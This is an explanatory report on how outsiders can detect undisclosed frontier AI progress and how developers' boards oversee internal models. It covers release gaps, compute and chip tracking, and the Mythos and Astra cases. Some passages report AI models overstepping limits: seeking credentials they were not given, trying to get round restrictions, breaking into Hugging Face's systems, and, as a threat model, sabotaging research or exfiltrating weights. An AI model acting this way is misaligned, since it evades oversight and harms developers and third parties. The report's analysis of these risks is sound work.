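# Detecting undisclosed AI progress from outside, and how boards oversee frontier developers

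## What frontier developers know before anyone else

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the United States, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI compete to be one. These companies test a new model and use it on their own projects before they sell it, so for weeks or months they have a better model than anyone else can buy. The press, investors, rivals, most officials and the public usually learn about the model near the end of that period, and the company's own directors may not learn about it much sooner.

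People now openly disagree about how large the difference has become. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios article of 24 November, more than two dozen unnamed sources told Mills (2026) that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people inside are debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and keep them for internal use. Mills gives no measurement to support "far more powerful", and many of her sources hold strong views in the debate they describe. Still, Anthropic did not dispute that description in its reply, which addressed only the proposal to withhold models ("Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe").

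### One model from training run to release

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a good example because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives dates for the internal steps as well as the public one. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards.

A training run begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. Mythos was pretrained on web pages, public and private datasets, and text produced by other models. Post-training then turns the predictor into an assistant with particular habits. Throughout the run, engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at a given moment. They also make variants, including a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, to test what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. At this stage the research team sees results daily.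 Executives, who have to find the computing power, know that a large run is under way and roughly how it is going, and directors know whatever executives have reported. Partners and governments normally have no specifics, and the public knows nothing about the run.

Anthropic had been letting staff use a snapshot of a model as soon as the tests run during training looked acceptable. When early signs during training suggested that Mythos had very strong general capabilities, the company instead held the first usable version back for 24 hours. Only a small group had access while specialists in alignment (making models behave as intended), interpretability (studying their inner workings) and security ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. Research leadership reviewed the resulting recommendation before lifting the block. OpenAI took a comparable step for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of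 September 2026. In a safety overview of the model, OpenAI describes encrypted checkpoints and an alignment evaluation that had to finish before internal use could start.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos to its staff, who used it widely. This was an internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the testing organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use "exclusively" by the organisation that develops it. The definition covers both a model that the company will release next month and a model that it will never release. It also leaves open how many employees have access, so the report distinguishes access for the whole company, for selected teams, and for a few leaders only.

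In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) instead treat a model as internally deployed if it does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research or maintaining training systems, even if customers can buy the same model. That makes sense for someone worried about accidents, since the danger comes from the work the model does. The Apollo definition is better for finding hidden progress, because a model already on sale is not hidden.

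The developer is still learning about the model at this point. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with earlier versions of the model, and the 24-hour review had missed the most concerning behaviours. Its automated tests could not reproduce the very long working sessions in which the worst behaviour appeared. Anthropic concedes that it was unaware of the level of risk when it first gave the model to staff. Outsiders trying to work out what a developer knows should therefore allow for a period when the model has an ability or unwanted behaviour that nobody has noticed yet.

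Before announcing the model, Anthropic gave it to several external groups, including government organisations, to examine risks such as cyberattack, loss of control and help with weapons. Selected customers tried it too. People in these positions usually know a good deal about one aspect of a model and may not talk about it. The public found out by accident, when a wrong default setting in Anthropic's publishing software left nearly 3,000 internal documents open to view, including draft announcements. *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that by 27 March the company had confirmed it was testing a new model it considered "a step change".

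The planned disclosure came on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began. Anthropic published the system card but did not put Mythos on general sale. It offered the model only to a limited set of organisations that maintain important software, and only for defensive security work. The gap can be longer, and Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it.

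The decision-makers Anthropic names in its account of these steps, research leadership and a Responsible Scaling Officer who rules on risk assessments, belong to management. Management consists of the chief executive and the other executives, who run the company from day to day. Above them is the board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them, approves the largest decisions and has legal duties to the company as a whole. Shareholders usually elect the board. The chief executive often has a seat on it, but most directors of a large company have other occupations, meet several times a year and depend on management for nearly everything they know about the business. The Safety Advisory Group that oversees OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, is made up of OpenAI's own leaders, though its name may suggest an outside check.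 Stix and colleagues describe a possible access arrangement in which the chief executive and senior executives can use a new model but the board cannot. They do not attribute this arrangement to any company.

### Why a model matters before release

METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, explains in its January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that merely possessing a powerful model, or using it in-house, can harm people who never bought anything. With most products, outsiders have little reason to care what the developer knows before release. A defective toy, for example, harms the child who plays with it, so a test before sale catches the problem in time.

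METR describes three ways a model can cause harm before its release. Someone may steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and so obtain the model whether or not the company releases it. Switching off a public service does not prevent theft, because the weights remain worth stealing for as long as they exist. Employees may misuse the model for their own ends. And a model used inside the company may pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to outside machines. A test just before release comes too late to guard against these risks. METR still regards such tests as probably necessary, but it wants companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest.

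According to the essay, secrecy also keeps people from preparing. People who know that a machine can produce photorealistic pictures of any scene can learn to distrust pictures, but the company's decision to keep the capability quiet leaves everyone else easy to fool.

Misbehaviour by internal models was largely a forecast when METR wrote, but it has since happened. Anthropic's monitoring found early versions of Mythos looking for login credentials they had not been given and trying to get round restrictions, though in fewer than one in 10,000 of the outputs it checked. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, during a test of their hacking ability, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mills counts this among the incidents that unreleased models caused. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) conceded that the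 risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their capabilities, and announced a two-week pause in some training. These cases concern unintended behaviour and do not test METR's points about thieves and insiders.

Outsiders also could not safely assume that developers were monitoring their internal AI use. The online essay *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* compares such use to a laboratory that handles pathogens, where a lapse inside can harm people outside, and advises readers to presume that a company lacks full monitoring unless it states otherwise. OpenAI's August statement supports that advice for the period before it. The company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and the largest training runs, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. It has since extended the coverage.

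### Existence, capability and pace

Someone who suspects a developer of hiding progress may want to know whether a model exists, what it can do, or how fast the developer is advancing. Evidence that settles one of these questions can be nearly useless for the others.

A model's existence is the easiest thing for outsiders to establish, because a leaked name is enough. The Mythos documents proved that the model existed, but the only information they contained about its abilities was draft publicity in which the company promised "dramatically higher scores" than the previous model.

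To judge capability, an outsider needs results on particular tasks, preferably ones that someone else can check. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) shared an internal model's attempted proofs from a set of ten research-level mathematics problems, which mathematicians could then assess. The proofs gave them evidence about one skill of one unreleased model, but not about its other skills, such as hacking. Even the developer may be unsure what a model can do overall. Anthropic reports that Mythos scored so close to the top on many of its tests that they could no longer distinguish levels of capability, so it relied on trends and staff opinions. Late in its evaluation, Anthropic also found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model.

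The pace of progress is even harder to determine, because it takes at least two comparable, dated measurements, so a single leak is not enough. A developer might have one very strong hidden model but be making slow progress, or have a small lead that doubles every few months, and these situations call for different responses. Charnock and colleagues propose disclosures that would help. Developers would report what share of the computing power they spend on running models goes to internal ones, and how those models score on a few standard tests of AI research skill. They would give new figures at each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. If computing power and staff move steadily towards internal use, the company may be automating its own research.

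Because of that last possibility, the cause of a jump matters as well as its size. Anthropic found that Mythos had improved by more than the earlier trend predicted. It attributed the excess to factors other than AI speeding up AI research. It also concluded that the model had not reached the company's threshold of compressing two years of progress into one, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. Outsiders could see the jump once the scores were public, but they largely had to take Anthropic's word for the explanation.

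### Withholding and misleading

A company that does not disclose a model leaves outsiders ignorant of it, but a company can also mislead them into a false belief without saying anything false. If staff are already using a stronger successor to the model on sale, calling the public model "the most capable we have built" would be a lie. Calling it "the most capable model available" would be true but would give many readers the same wrong idea.

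Between 24 February and 7 April 2026, Anthropic's staff were using Mythos while the strongest model in the company's latest risk report, a periodic assessment of the dangers from its models, was the older Claude Opus 4.6. A reader who assumed Anthropic had nothing more capable than the models in the report would have been wrong. Whether Anthropic misled that reader depends on what it had promised the report would cover. The system card describes such reports as covering "all of our models at the time of publication", and an omission is more serious when the promised scope is broader.

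Access to a model is also distinct from access to information about it. Anthropic withheld Mythos from general sale but published about 240 pages on it. A company can also sell one model to everyone and say nothing about the next.

Developers have legitimate commercial and security reasons for secrecy. Charnock and colleagues accept that details of internal models could reveal research strategy, or alert rivals to a new training run long before release. They add that describing safeguards could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, evade them. METR grants that secrecy about a model gives some protection against theft, and compares it to the way a responsible researcher who finds a software flaw does not announce it immediately.

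Unfinished testing is a weaker reason to withhold a finding than it seems, because a company can publish the finding and call it preliminary. Model snapshots do differ, and an early result can mislead in either direction. But OpenAI says it found on 7 August that Astra *might* have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its framework, and it had told the public by 18 August. It confirmed the finding on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

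Competition gives companies the broadest reason for secrecy. Trade secrets and security mostly justify withholding details, but competition can make a company want to hide that a model exists at all. Stix and colleagues argue that if the first company to build human-level AI stands to take the whole market, it gains by keeping its best models, and any news of them, from rivals. Charnock and colleagues raise the more public-spirited concern that news of one company shifting its computing power to internal use could push the others to speed up. That concern deserves some weight, but the higher the stakes of the competition, the less comfortable it is to let a competitor decide what to disclose.

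The main argument against secrecy is that outsiders have no source of information about internal AI systems other than the developer. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a released product generates user complaints, independent research and press coverage even if the company doesn't want them, whereas internal use generates none of these. Regulators cannot reliably establish which internal systems exist, what they can do or how the company uses them. Nuclear plants, by contrast, have government inspectors on site, and drug companies file trial plans and results before and during testing. Kwon and Casper add that internal models help to build the next public ones, so choices that outsiders cannot examine affect the models the public later uses.

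Charnock and colleagues think most of the conflict can be resolved by publishing summaries, sharing details with regulators and auditors in confidence, and allowing a short delay where timing is sensitive. This addresses the worries about trade secrets and security fairly well. It is less effective when a company wants to hide its lead, since the company would still write the summary.

Disclosure is still tied to release. *Path to Astra* left the fuller safety results for the system card "at launch", and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that transparency about releases has grown while far less is known about how companies decide on internal deployment. If developers keep their best models internal permanently, no launch will prompt a system card. Anthropic voluntarily wrote one for Mythos without a general release.

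## Estimating how far internal models run ahead of released ones

The release gap is the difference, in time or in capability, between a developer's best internal model and its best public one. Outsiders can seldom measure it while it exists, but developers often publish dates afterwards in system cards and research announcements, and anyone can use these to calculate the gap in time.

A model's internal lead can be measured from its first internal use to either the first official details, when outsiders learn about it, or general release, when they can test it themselves. For Claude Mythos Preview, the first interval was a month, and the second has no end date because Anthropic did not plan a general release.

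### Five dated cases

Where there is no date for first internal use, the gap in this table starts at another early sign of the model, such as a result the developer announced. A blank cell means no firm date is available.

| Model | Clock starts | First official details | General release | Days to details | Days to release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 (OpenAI starts recruiting outside testers) | March 2023 | March 2023 | about 210 | about 210 |
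| OpenAI's Olympiad model | July 2025 (contest result) | July 2025 | | | |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 (staff use) | 27 March 2026 | | 31 | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 August 2026 (mathematical results) | 1 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 (rollout begins) | | 33 |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | 1 September 2026 (agents start work) | 8 September 2026 | | 7 | |

GPT-4's starting date is approximate. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes OpenAI's statement that in August 2022 it began recruiting experts to probe the model. That fits Buck's estimate that OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before release, given in *How useful is the information you get*, an essay on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research. Counting from the start of internal use instead gives roughly 180 days, since Stix and colleagues put internal use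 at six months.

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. A blog post at the time, *OpenAI’s gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, complained that the company gave few details and said the claim needed independent checking. The model could spend hours on a problem. It was not GPT-5, which OpenAI launched a few weeks later. On 28 August, *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) said the experimental model's release was still months away.

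OpenAI gave the Olympiad model no product name, so outsiders cannot easily tell which later product contains it, if any does. They have the same difficulty with the internal model that attempted the First Proof problems in February 2026, and with the general-purpose model that OpenAI used in May to disprove a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

Astra is easier to follow because OpenAI named it early. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on ten long-standing problems. Simon Willison's note of the same name (2026), dated 1 August, quotes OpenAI crediting them to "an internal version of Astra, our next major model". OpenAI began rolling Astra out to a limited set of organisations on 3 September. The internal version was therefore at least 33 days ahead of the release, since it must have existed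 before it produced the results.

### The model behind the 722 manuscripts

At that September launch, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* called the product "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Two days earlier, the company had started running agents on a better internal model. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying on 8 September that the internal model was "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". OpenAI could reply that it was comparing products, or that it had not finished training the newer model. Still, a customer who took the launch slogan literally was mistaken until that disclosure five days later.

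OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) dates the start of the model's training to 28 August. According to the account quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI heard rumours on 1 September that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. It set its agents to work on all the open ones. About 88 hours later, they had a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step. The four days from 28 August to 1 September are far too short to pretrain a frontier model, so the August date probably marks a later stage of training.

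On 6 October, OpenAI released many more results from the same model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* counts 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, including solutions to hundreds of open questions. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, an existing paid service. OpenAI said it was working to release the model "responsibly" but gave no date.

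These manuscripts are much better evidence of unreleased capability than the Olympiad medal, because a computer can check many of the proofs and OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had tried. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* puts that number at about 4,000. OpenAI had given no such number for Astra's ten results in August, as Willison noticed, so those could have come from twenty attempts or two thousand. Dividing 372 families by 4,000 problems gives the newer model a success rate of a little under a tenth, but this is a loose estimate because a family can bundle several results. OpenAI concedes that some of the proofs it has not yet formalised may contain errors, and The Free Press Journal notes that nobody had independently verified the claims.

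The Navier–Stokes proof is harder to interpret as a measure of the gap. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related problems with the help of Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and they had a breakthrough on 15 August. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained the internal model on their Codex sessions. By Buckmaster's account, which Willison quotes, OpenAI replied that the model had not looked up user data, but it did not answer the question about training. If their drafts did enter the training data, the proof is weaker evidence of what the model can do unaided. If they did not, two experts had still produced closely related work using models already on sale, although this took them most of a year and the internal model's agents needed four days.

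To estimate the capability gap, an outsider would need to know how many of the same 4,000 problems Astra can solve. The manuscripts alone show that the internal model is very good at mathematics, but not how much better it is than Astra.

### Days, points and months of progress

Researchers face a similar measurement problem when they compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute, compares them using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. It finds that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 index points. In an earlier edition of the comparison, it reported a lag of three months, or about 7 points. The lag therefore grew by a third in months but only by about a seventh in points.

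The release gap can also be measured a third way, as the number of days between first internal use and release. Suppose public models normally gain 2 index points a month, and a developer has an internal model that scores 8 points higher than any public model, which it releases after 30 days of internal use. The gap is 30 days, 8 index points, or four months of trend progress, because public models would normally take four months to gain 8 points. All three figures are correct, so someone who wants to alarm or reassure an audience can choose whichever suits that purpose.

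Outsiders can usually calculate the gap between internal and released models only in days, which doesn't measure how good the internal model is. For example, a developer that holds back a minor update for six months has a long gap that hardly matters.

The number of points a model can gain over its predecessor depends on the test. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, so its successor can gain at most two points there, however much better it is. OpenAI turned to unsolved problems because its existing mathematics tests had become too easy for its models. Anthropic had the same problem with Mythos.

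Converting points into months requires a trend, and people disagree about which trend to use. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Delaney and Acharya cite its finding that this length doubled about every seven months. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* adds that the doubling time fell to a few months in 2024 and 2025. If an internal model can handle tasks four times as long as the public one can, it is two doublings ahead. That lead is 14 months at seven months per doubling, but only eight months at four months per doubling.

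### What holds a model back and what pushes it out

Safety work delays some releases and cancels others. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report. Developers can also hold a model back until they have a cheaper version. Researchers can use a model that thinks for hours about one problem, as the Olympiad model did, but such a model is hard to offer in a product with millions of users. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, launched on 17 November, beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost.

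AI policy researchers Delaney and Acharya put most weight on a different motive. Once models can do the work of software engineers and AI researchers, a company gains more by using its best model to build the next one than by selling the same help to its rivals. Those models then speed up the company's research, which gives it more reason to keep them in-house. They expect the gap to widen as a result, and some important systems may never reach the public. They call these unseen systems the "hidden frontier".

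The size of the gap also determines how much a thief can gain. Delaney and Acharya argue that a foreign government that copies released models will always be behind, but one that steals an internal model catches up with the leader at once. They do see one benefit in the delay, which can serve as an "adaptation buffer" during which security firms use the new model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers can use it. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos followed roughly this plan. A long gap is therefore less worrying if defenders have access to the model in the meantime than if only the developer does.

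The argument about incentives is plausible, but the 2025 article offers thin evidence for it. Its main example of a privately held research tool is "Gemini for Google", a coding assistant that Google trained on its own proprietary data. Google has an obvious reason to keep such a tool inside the company, even if the underlying model is no better than the one it sells. The Olympiad model is a better example of a hidden capability, but OpenAI announced it within days of the contest.

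Competition and the need for revenue, however, push companies to release models sooner. An unreleased model earns nothing from customers, and competitors may catch up before the company releases it. According to Obsolete, ChatGPT launched in late 2022 on technology that was nearly a year old, but after GPT-4, companies began releasing models almost as soon as they had trained them. Buck agrees that developers now release models fairly quickly, and doubts that OpenAI could still keep a leading model to itself for seven months.

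He also describes how this could reverse. If one company's models speed up its research so much that it is confident of staying ahead, it faces less pressure to release, and the gap between its internal tools and public products grows. So Buck disagrees with Delaney and Acharya less than it seems, because he is describing a close race and they are worried about what happens when one company is winning.

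### Whether the gap is growing

The table's figures in days do not support the claim that the gap is growing. The gap was about 210 days for GPT-4. Buck adds o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which was released in September 2024, about ten months after November 2023, by which time an early form known as Q* existed. Astra reached its first customers 33 days after OpenAI published its mathematical results. The newer mathematics model was still unreleased on 6 October, 35 days after its agents started work. If GPT-6.2 Astra is the same model under a product name, which is only a guess, the gap was 77 days.

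However, GPT-4's figure is counted from when OpenAI was looking for testers, while Astra's is counted from when the company had finished results to show. For Astra to match GPT-4's 210 days, OpenAI would need to have had it in early February 2026. A gap that long would be surprising in the current market, but the published dates do not rule it out.

A day in 2026 may also bring more progress than a day in 2022. If METR's doubling time has fallen from seven months to four, progress is 1.75 times as fast, and Astra's 33 days equal about 58 days at the older pace. That is still far short of 210, so faster progress at rates near these does not support the claim on its own.

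The stronger case for a growing gap rests on the developer's lead on a given date, not the delay before each model's release. When Astra went on sale on 3 September, the gap remained because the company was already using the mathematics model internally. Something similar seems to have happened in November. OpenAI has published a chart of its models' log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi interprets the chart as showing a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model. A company could release every model within six weeks and still always have a better one in-house. Whether that lead is growing depends on the difference in capability between successive models, which can't be determined from release dates alone.

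### The models that nobody outside can count

The table contains only models that outsiders eventually heard about, so the average delay calculated from it tends to be too short. Suppose that four models enter internal use in the same January. Their developers reveal the first after one month, the second after three and the third after nine, and never reveal the fourth. In May, an outsider knows of two models and calculates an average delay of two months. By the following January, the outsider knows of three, and the average has risen to over four months, still without counting the fourth.

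Recent cases will always look quick because the slow ones are not yet public. This effect could explain part of the apparent fall from 210 days to 33. Mythos might also have taken longer to appear if it had not leaked.

Developers also choose what to show. All of OpenAI's early disclosures described here, from the Olympiad medal to the 722 manuscripts, concern mathematics, where a success is impressive, fairly easy to check and unlikely to frighten anyone. An equally large lead in hacking would make a less attractive announcement. miclchen warns that published testing times may not be typical either, because many developers gave outside testers early access without stating for how long.

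One way to estimate the gap is to ask people who know about the hidden models. Buck estimates that working inside a frontier company would be about as useful to him as seeing 2.5 months into the future, and the median answer from company staff he asked was similar. He is unsure of the figure, and it is not an estimate of the release gap itself, because it covers everything that helps in making AI safer, including training methods and how companies handle problems. The figure would presumably be higher for someone who relies on newspapers, since Buck talks to company researchers all the time.

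The intervals in the table are best treated as minimums. Delaney and Acharya want the US government to require more transparency about companies' most capable internal systems. Reports from companies would correct for the missing cases only if they gave the date each model was first used internally and included models that are never released.

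## Inferring progress from compute, spending, hiring and products

Until developers report when they start using each model, outsiders have to look for traces of hidden progress. A company needs buildings, chips, money and people to train a better model, and it can't hide all of them. But most of these traces also have an ordinary explanation, usually that the company has more customers. They are also much better evidence of a company's spending than of what its best model can do.

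### Data centres

A large data centre is hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers find sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. They look for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. They can estimate how much heat the building can shed, and therefore how much power its computers can draw, by counting the fans on the cooling units. Permits provide more details, because backup diesel generators normally need an air quality permit and local governments often post the documents online.

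The power estimates are fairly good. Epoch obtained the true cooling capacity in two cases, and its estimates were nearly exact. Where it had only another estimate for comparison, its model gave between 77% and 118% of that figure. These results somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because Epoch had adjusted the model using the same reference data. Epoch also made one large error at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, where it mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts. The researchers noticed because no building of that size could use so much power, but they might have missed a smaller error of the same kind.

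Epoch's database is missing many sites. On 3 December 2026, Epoch estimated that it covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (90% interval 30% to 79%). FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that SemiAnalysis, the main rival tracker, sells its data privately, so outsiders can't easily use it to fill the gaps. The two trackers also sometimes disagree. According to *Data Centers 2026*, Epoch expects Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, to be the first to reach one gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth.

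Outsiders can often see a developer's future computing capacity before the developer can use it. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) puts the time from construction to operation at between just over a year and about 3.6 years. But the developer may not yet have decided what to train in a new data center, and may want it only to serve customers. Epoch often cannot tell which company uses a site, because rental deals are often secret.

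Most plans for detecting secret AI projects focus on locating data centers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sets of proposals for enforcing an international AI agreement, of which six include satellite surveillance and five include monitoring power consumption. Frontier developers, however, usually hide what happens inside data centers the public already knows about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that power readings may help distinguish AI development from deployment, but outsiders rarely have those readings. Even with them, outsiders might not be able to detect AI agents doing research inside the company. These agents run a finished model, as a customer-facing product does, so their power use could look like ordinary deployment.

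### Chips and cloud contracts

Chip shipments give outsiders a second estimate of capacity, a month or more after the quarter ends. On 4 November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Broadcom had shipped about 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, in the third quarter. Together, these TPUs have the same computing power as 2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, the usual unit of comparison. Epoch assumes that chips enter use about three months after they are sold, so the estimate may appear before these have been used much.

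The buyer of a chip may not be its user. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that Anthropic rents some of Google's capacity, while Google allocates some internally to Google DeepMind. A large purchase by Google could therefore mean more research at DeepMind, more cloud customers, or more work by a rival such as Anthropic. Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* says that DeepMind's capacity at the end of 2025 could have been between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The figures are a little firmer for companies without a large parent. Epoch's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million.

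Cloud contracts show how much computing power managers expected to need when they signed. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. A company that sells shares to the public should describe large commitments in its prospectus, as Anthropic will have to. Accounts show what a company spent, but they arrive much later. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which reached the public through the journalist Ed Zitron. OpenAI had costs of $34 billion and paid close to half of that to Microsoft.

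None of these totals separates a secret training run from a company's other work. According to a newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, final training runs account for a minority of spending on computing power even within the research budget. A company could double its research spending to run more small experiments without training a larger model.

### From chips to operations

Suppose an outsider learns that a developer has put 100,000 H100 chips to work on one training run. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of that speed. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, and the total is:

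100,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations

Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would therefore be large but not extraordinary in late 2026.

The 40% is probably too high. When estimating research spending, Epoch AI assumes 15% to 35% for pretraining and 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Those assumptions give quite different totals for the same chips over 90 days.

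| Work | Share of top speed | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 40% | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| Pretraining, high | 35% | 2.7 × 10^26 |
| Pretraining, low | 15% | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Reinforcement learning, high | 20% | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| Reinforcement learning, low | 5% | 3.9 × 10^25 |

The estimate can also be too low. An H100 works about twice as fast with less precise 8-bit numbers, which Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs now use. At 40% of that speed, the total would be 6 × 10^26, sixteen times the lowest figure in the table. The outsider has also guessed how many days the run lasted, and a run half as long would use half as many operations.

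Establishing that a company had not set aside a cluster of this size would be much harder than finding one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the power draw of 100,000 H100s as about 130 megawatts, close to the 147 megawatts that Epoch estimates for a single building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. But Epoch's low and high figures for DeepMind differ by 1.5 million H100-equivalents, enough for fifteen such clusters.

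The better way to estimate a published model's training compute is to count the operations from its design and the amount of data. Epoch AI prefers this method in *Estimation* because hardware-based estimates typically require extra assumptions. But a company hiding a model would not publish the details this method needs, so outsiders have to estimate from the hardware.

### From operations to capability

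Even an exact count of operations would not reveal how good the model is, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power. For example, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI likely trained GPT-5 with less computing power than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better on a range of tests.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate how quickly methods improve. They put 179 models on a single scale, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and described a model's position on it with the equation

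C = k ln F + b

where C is capability, F is the number of training operations, k measures how much capability rises as F grows, and b represents the quality of the developer's methods. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each generation share the same methods and differ in computing power. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computing power needed to reach a given score therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

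That figure is very uncertain. The three Llama generations give such different values of k that the yearly factor could be anywhere from 1 (no improvement) to 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6, while *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60.

Suppose the developer in the worked example has methods one year ahead of anything public. Its 3 × 10^26 operations would then be equivalent to about 1.8 × 10^27 with public methods on the central estimate, and to between 3 × 10^26 and 1.5 × 10^28 across the full range. Ho and colleagues find that a year of better methods adds about 0.3 units of capability at constant computing power, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5, and that leading models gain about 0.55 units a year in total. The secret methods would thus be worth six or seven months of normal progress, with a range of two to eleven months that satellite images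 cannot narrow.

Algorithmic progress may not have a single rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated efficiency gains to two changes whose benefits depend on computing power. One was the switch from older networks to the transformer, the design behind current language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and training data. If later improvements behave similarly, outsiders who test a new method on a small model may badly underestimate its value to a company with very large computing clusters.

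### People, papers and products

Staffing changes could reveal what a company expects its own AI to do. A developer that automates its research might stop hiring junior researchers while its computing power keeps growing. The large developers are still adding staff. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* finds, using Epoch's data, that OpenAI's workforce is growing 1.7 times a year and Anthropic's is tripling. Market research firms often report higher headcounts than the press reports Epoch uses, so a small change in hiring would be hard to detect.

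Job advertisements appear before the work starts, which makes them timelier than headcounts. In March 2026, Denain and Hutcheson of Epoch AI found that frontier companies were quickly adding jobs in sales and marketing. They also found hints about future products in the advertisements. Companies that intended to keep their best models to themselves would have less use for a large sales force, although they might still want one to sell weaker models.

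Departures are harder to interpret. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 Effective Altruism Forum essay, points out that a company could reassign the people it had replaced with AI, or dismiss them and say it wanted a smaller, more talented staff. Outsiders would have no particular reason to doubt that explanation.

One recent spending figure comes closer to measuring research itself. On 5 October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month. At that rate, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so the trend cannot last long. The growth is consistent with AI speeding up the company's research, but also with researchers having recently started giving agents work they used to do themselves, whether or not the results were any better.

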